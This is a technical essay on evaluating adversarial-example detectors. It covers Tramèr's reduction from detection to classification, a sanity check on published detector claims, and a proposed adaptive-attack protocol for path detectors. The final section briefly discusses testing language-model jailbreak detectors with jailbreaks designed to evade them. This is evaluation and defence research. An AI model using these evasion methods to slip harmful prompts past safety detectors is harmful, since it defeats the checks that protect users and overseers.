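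Suppose a detector is robust for a panda image when no pixel changes by more than 8 levels out of 255, and an attacker alters the image by up to 4 levels per pixel. If the detector accepts the altered image, the new classifier outputs that image's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels per pixel of the altered one for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of the image it finds.

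This search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the original panda image is within 4 levels of the attacked one and the detector accepts it. Any other image it finds must also have the label "panda", because the whole search range is within 8 levels of the original, and the detector accepts no wrongly labelled image in that range. For example, if a pixel was 100 in the original and the attacker raised it to 104, the search covers values from 100 to 108.

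The same principle applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but correct only one.

Carrying out the construction exactly is infeasible because the search is too large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with nine options for each, the search covers about 10^2931 images. A gradient search would be much faster but might miss the required images.

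Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but much less on new ones. The construction needs no additional training data, so a detector far better than the best classifiers would also be a breakthrough in classification. This is the weakest step in the argument because, as Tramèr acknowledges, nobody knows whether enormous computation at inference time could make classifiers more robust.

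The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier robust to changes of 4 levels, a detector can reject any image within 4 levels of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector is robust to changes of 8 levels, although it also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust. Ignoring computation, the option to reject images therefore lets a system handle changes up to twice as large, but no larger.

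### Checking a claim against the best classifiers

Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy in this sense, but a lower bound on what they claim is easy to compute:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate − the classifier's ordinary error rate.

Tramèr examined one detector that wrongly flagged 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed at most 19% of its inventors' adaptive attacks. Its classifier had an error rate of 5%. These rates add up to at most 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of only 10% against perturbations half as large, so he concluded that the inventors' adaptive attack was probably far from the strongest possible.

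Tramèr checked 14 detectors this way, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, which wasn't enough evidence for that implied claim.

Robust classifiers have since improved. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks classifiers by their accuracy under standard attacks. As of May 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model scored 73.71% under attacks with changes of up to 8/255, and 93.68% on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for a model that RobustBench lists at 73.10%, so small differences mean little. Any claim that a detector scores much more than 75% against changes of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 should therefore be treated with suspicion.

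A detector's claim about changes of 8/255 should be compared with classifiers' accuracy at 4/255, which RobustBench doesn't rank for CIFAR-10. Tramèr gave that accuracy as about 79% in 2021. Comparable models from the paper he cites scored about 88.5% on unaltered images and 64% at 8/255, so 79% is about 60% of the way from the lower score to the higher. If the same proportion holds for the current best model, it would score about 86% at 4/255. By this rough estimate, a detector that claims 90% at 8/255 would still be better than the accuracy of current classifiers implies, but by much less than in 2021.

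RobustBench ranks ImageNet classifiers at 4/255, which suits a claim about detection at 8/255. Bunzel reports robust accuracies of about 26% to 64% for these models, but the upper end is approximate because some of the paper's captions disagree with its text. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 53.6% for one model on 1,000 images, in a comparison that left out some of the strongest models.

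Ptolemy's results on AlexNet pass the check easily. Tramèr excluded papers that gave only an AUC, because an AUC doesn't determine the two error rates. If we assume bell-shaped scores, Ptolemy's AUC of 0.94 corresponds to missing 29% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. AlexNet also misclassifies 45% of test images, which leaves a bound of 21% on robust accuracy. Even a perfect detector could not raise robust accuracy above AlexNet's ordinary 55%, which the best robust classifiers probably match at 4/255. The check therefore reveals little when the protected classifier is this inaccurate.

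For DenseNet, however, the claim is 100% detection with no false positives. If that held for every attack up to some size, the construction would produce a classifier that lost no accuracy under attacks up to half that size. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench loses 20 percentage points of accuracy at an attack size of 8/255. The DenseNet result is therefore believable only for the particular attacks that Gan and colleagues tried.

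A detector can pass the check and still not be robust. The detector that compares logits with and without noise passed, because it implied a robust accuracy of 66%, below the 79% that classifiers had reached. Hosseini and colleagues defeated it by mimicry, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero by matching the logits of a real image from another class.

### What the theorem does not rule out

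The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection, and a detector that withstands perturbations twice as large as a classifier can could be worth having. Some evidence suggests this is possible with a reasonable amount of computation. Tramèr compares certified systems, which are mathematically proven to resist every attack within a set limit. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 4/255, and an efficient certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

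The theorem also concerns worst-case attacks, so a detector could stop attackers who don't know about it, or who can make only a few attempts, without implying anything about robust classification. The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality, under which two changes of size 4 add up to a change of at most 8. Malicious prompts are further outside its scope, because there is usually no original prompt that the attacker has slightly altered and no correct label for a classifier to recover.

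### A protocol for path detectors

General guidance leaves the most important choices to the tester. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on a 2019 checklist, which recommends using adaptive attacks, trying a variety of methods and checking that each attack has run long enough. The paper also describes AutoAttack, a popular set of four automated attacks designed to meet some of these recommendations.

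Automated attacks such as AutoAttack are poorly suited to testing path detectors. Croce and colleagues accept a model for their standard evaluation only if it has usable gradients, makes no random choices and runs no optimisation of its own. Ptolemy fails the first condition because its thresholds and random forest block gradients, and Wang and colleagues' method fails the third because its gates need a 30-step optimisation. AutoAttack also only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

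Gan and colleagues followed the 2019 checklist by stating what the attacker knew, running an adaptive attack and confirming that it had converged. A test can meet all these requirements and still have the wrong target, so a protocol for path detectors has to specify the target.

One attack should aim directly at containment, meaning that the important neurons lie inside the class path. With an absolute threshold φ, a suitable penalty is

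Σ max(0, sᵢ − φ + m), summing over the neurons i outside the class path.

Here sᵢ is the neuron's partial sum and m is a small safety margin. With φ at 0.2 and m at 0.01, an outside neuron with a partial sum of 0.22 adds 0.03, and one at 0.15 adds nothing. Neurons inside the class path never add anything. The search therefore works only on neurons that don't yet satisfy the detector. A second attack should match all the activations of a real image, as Gan and colleagues did, because it may succeed on images where the containment attack gets stuck.

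Testers should try several substitutes for the threshold, since any one might fail for reasons unrelated to the detector. They could use smooth curves of different steepness, the penalty above, a path held fixed during each step, and slopes estimated from many small changes to the image. They should also try several wrong classes for each image, using each class's own path, and keep any result that passes the real detector.

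The tests need to run the attack both with and without a limit on how much it can change the input. Limits such as 4/255 and 8/255 allow comparison with other defences. Without a limit, the attack should always succeed, so a failure suggests that the attack itself is faulty. Tramèr and colleagues spotted an error in the original test of a speech-recognition defence in this way. Their corrected attack always succeeded and needed a median change of 46 units, only slightly more than the 41 needed against an undefended system.

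The main result should be the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and escape detection at a fixed false positive rate. Bryniarski and colleagues use this measure with a false positive rate of 5%. A rate of 1% or 0.1% would be more realistic for a service that sees few attacks, though measuring it takes many more benign images. At 0.1%, 10,000 benign images should produce about ten false alarms, but the count could range from about 5 to 18 by chance. The testers should set the threshold on one set of benign images and measure the false positive rate on another.

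Some of the benign images should be unusual, such as dark, blurred or foggy photographs and pictures from a different camera, because a detector can appear robust by rejecting everything unfamiliar. Ready-made collections of degraded images are available. Changing the source of the data can matter a lot, as the error rates of prompt detectors have shown. Croce and colleagues tested classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary classifier scored 74.4% and three robust ones scored between 22% and 39%, so resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee good performance on foggy images.

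Finally, the attackers should be independent of the detector's inventors and have the code, weights and class paths. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors and succeeded against all of them far more often than the original evaluations had indicated. The attackers should also send their altered images to the inventors, who can confirm that the real detector accepts them.

A detector would do well if joint success stayed low at 8/255, if more steps and new substitutes did not raise it, and if unlimited attacks succeeded only by making obvious changes. Testers should check their attack for flaws before believing results that imply a classifier far better than any known.

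### How far the published tests go

Ptolemy has had the most thorough published test of any of the image path detectors described here.

| Requirement | Ptolemy's published test |
|---|---|
| Attack aimed at containment | No result reported |
| Attack that matches all activations | Yes |
| Several substitutes for the threshold | Several tried, results given for one |
| Limited changes | No |
| Unlimited changes | Yes, but no rate of joint success |
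| Detection at a low, fixed false positive rate | No, the adaptive results give only an overall accuracy |
| Unusual benign images | No |
| Independent attackers | None known, though the AlexNet code and class paths are public |

The earlier tests by Wang and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues included no attack designed to keep the path normal, so they meet none of the requirements for a test against an informed attacker. The evaluation of NeuroTrace, the graph-based detector, measured the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, but used only 200 benign images.

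Among the language-model detectors, MTK comes closest to such a test. It was attacked using three substitutes for its ranking step, but its developers ran the attacks themselves and only estimated how often they would beat both the detector and the model. LCF's published test included no jailbreaks designed to evade it. A test for prompts would need to limit something other than pixel changes, such as the number of attempts or the amount of text the attacker may add. It would count an attack as successful only if the detector failed to flag it and the model gave the harmful answer.
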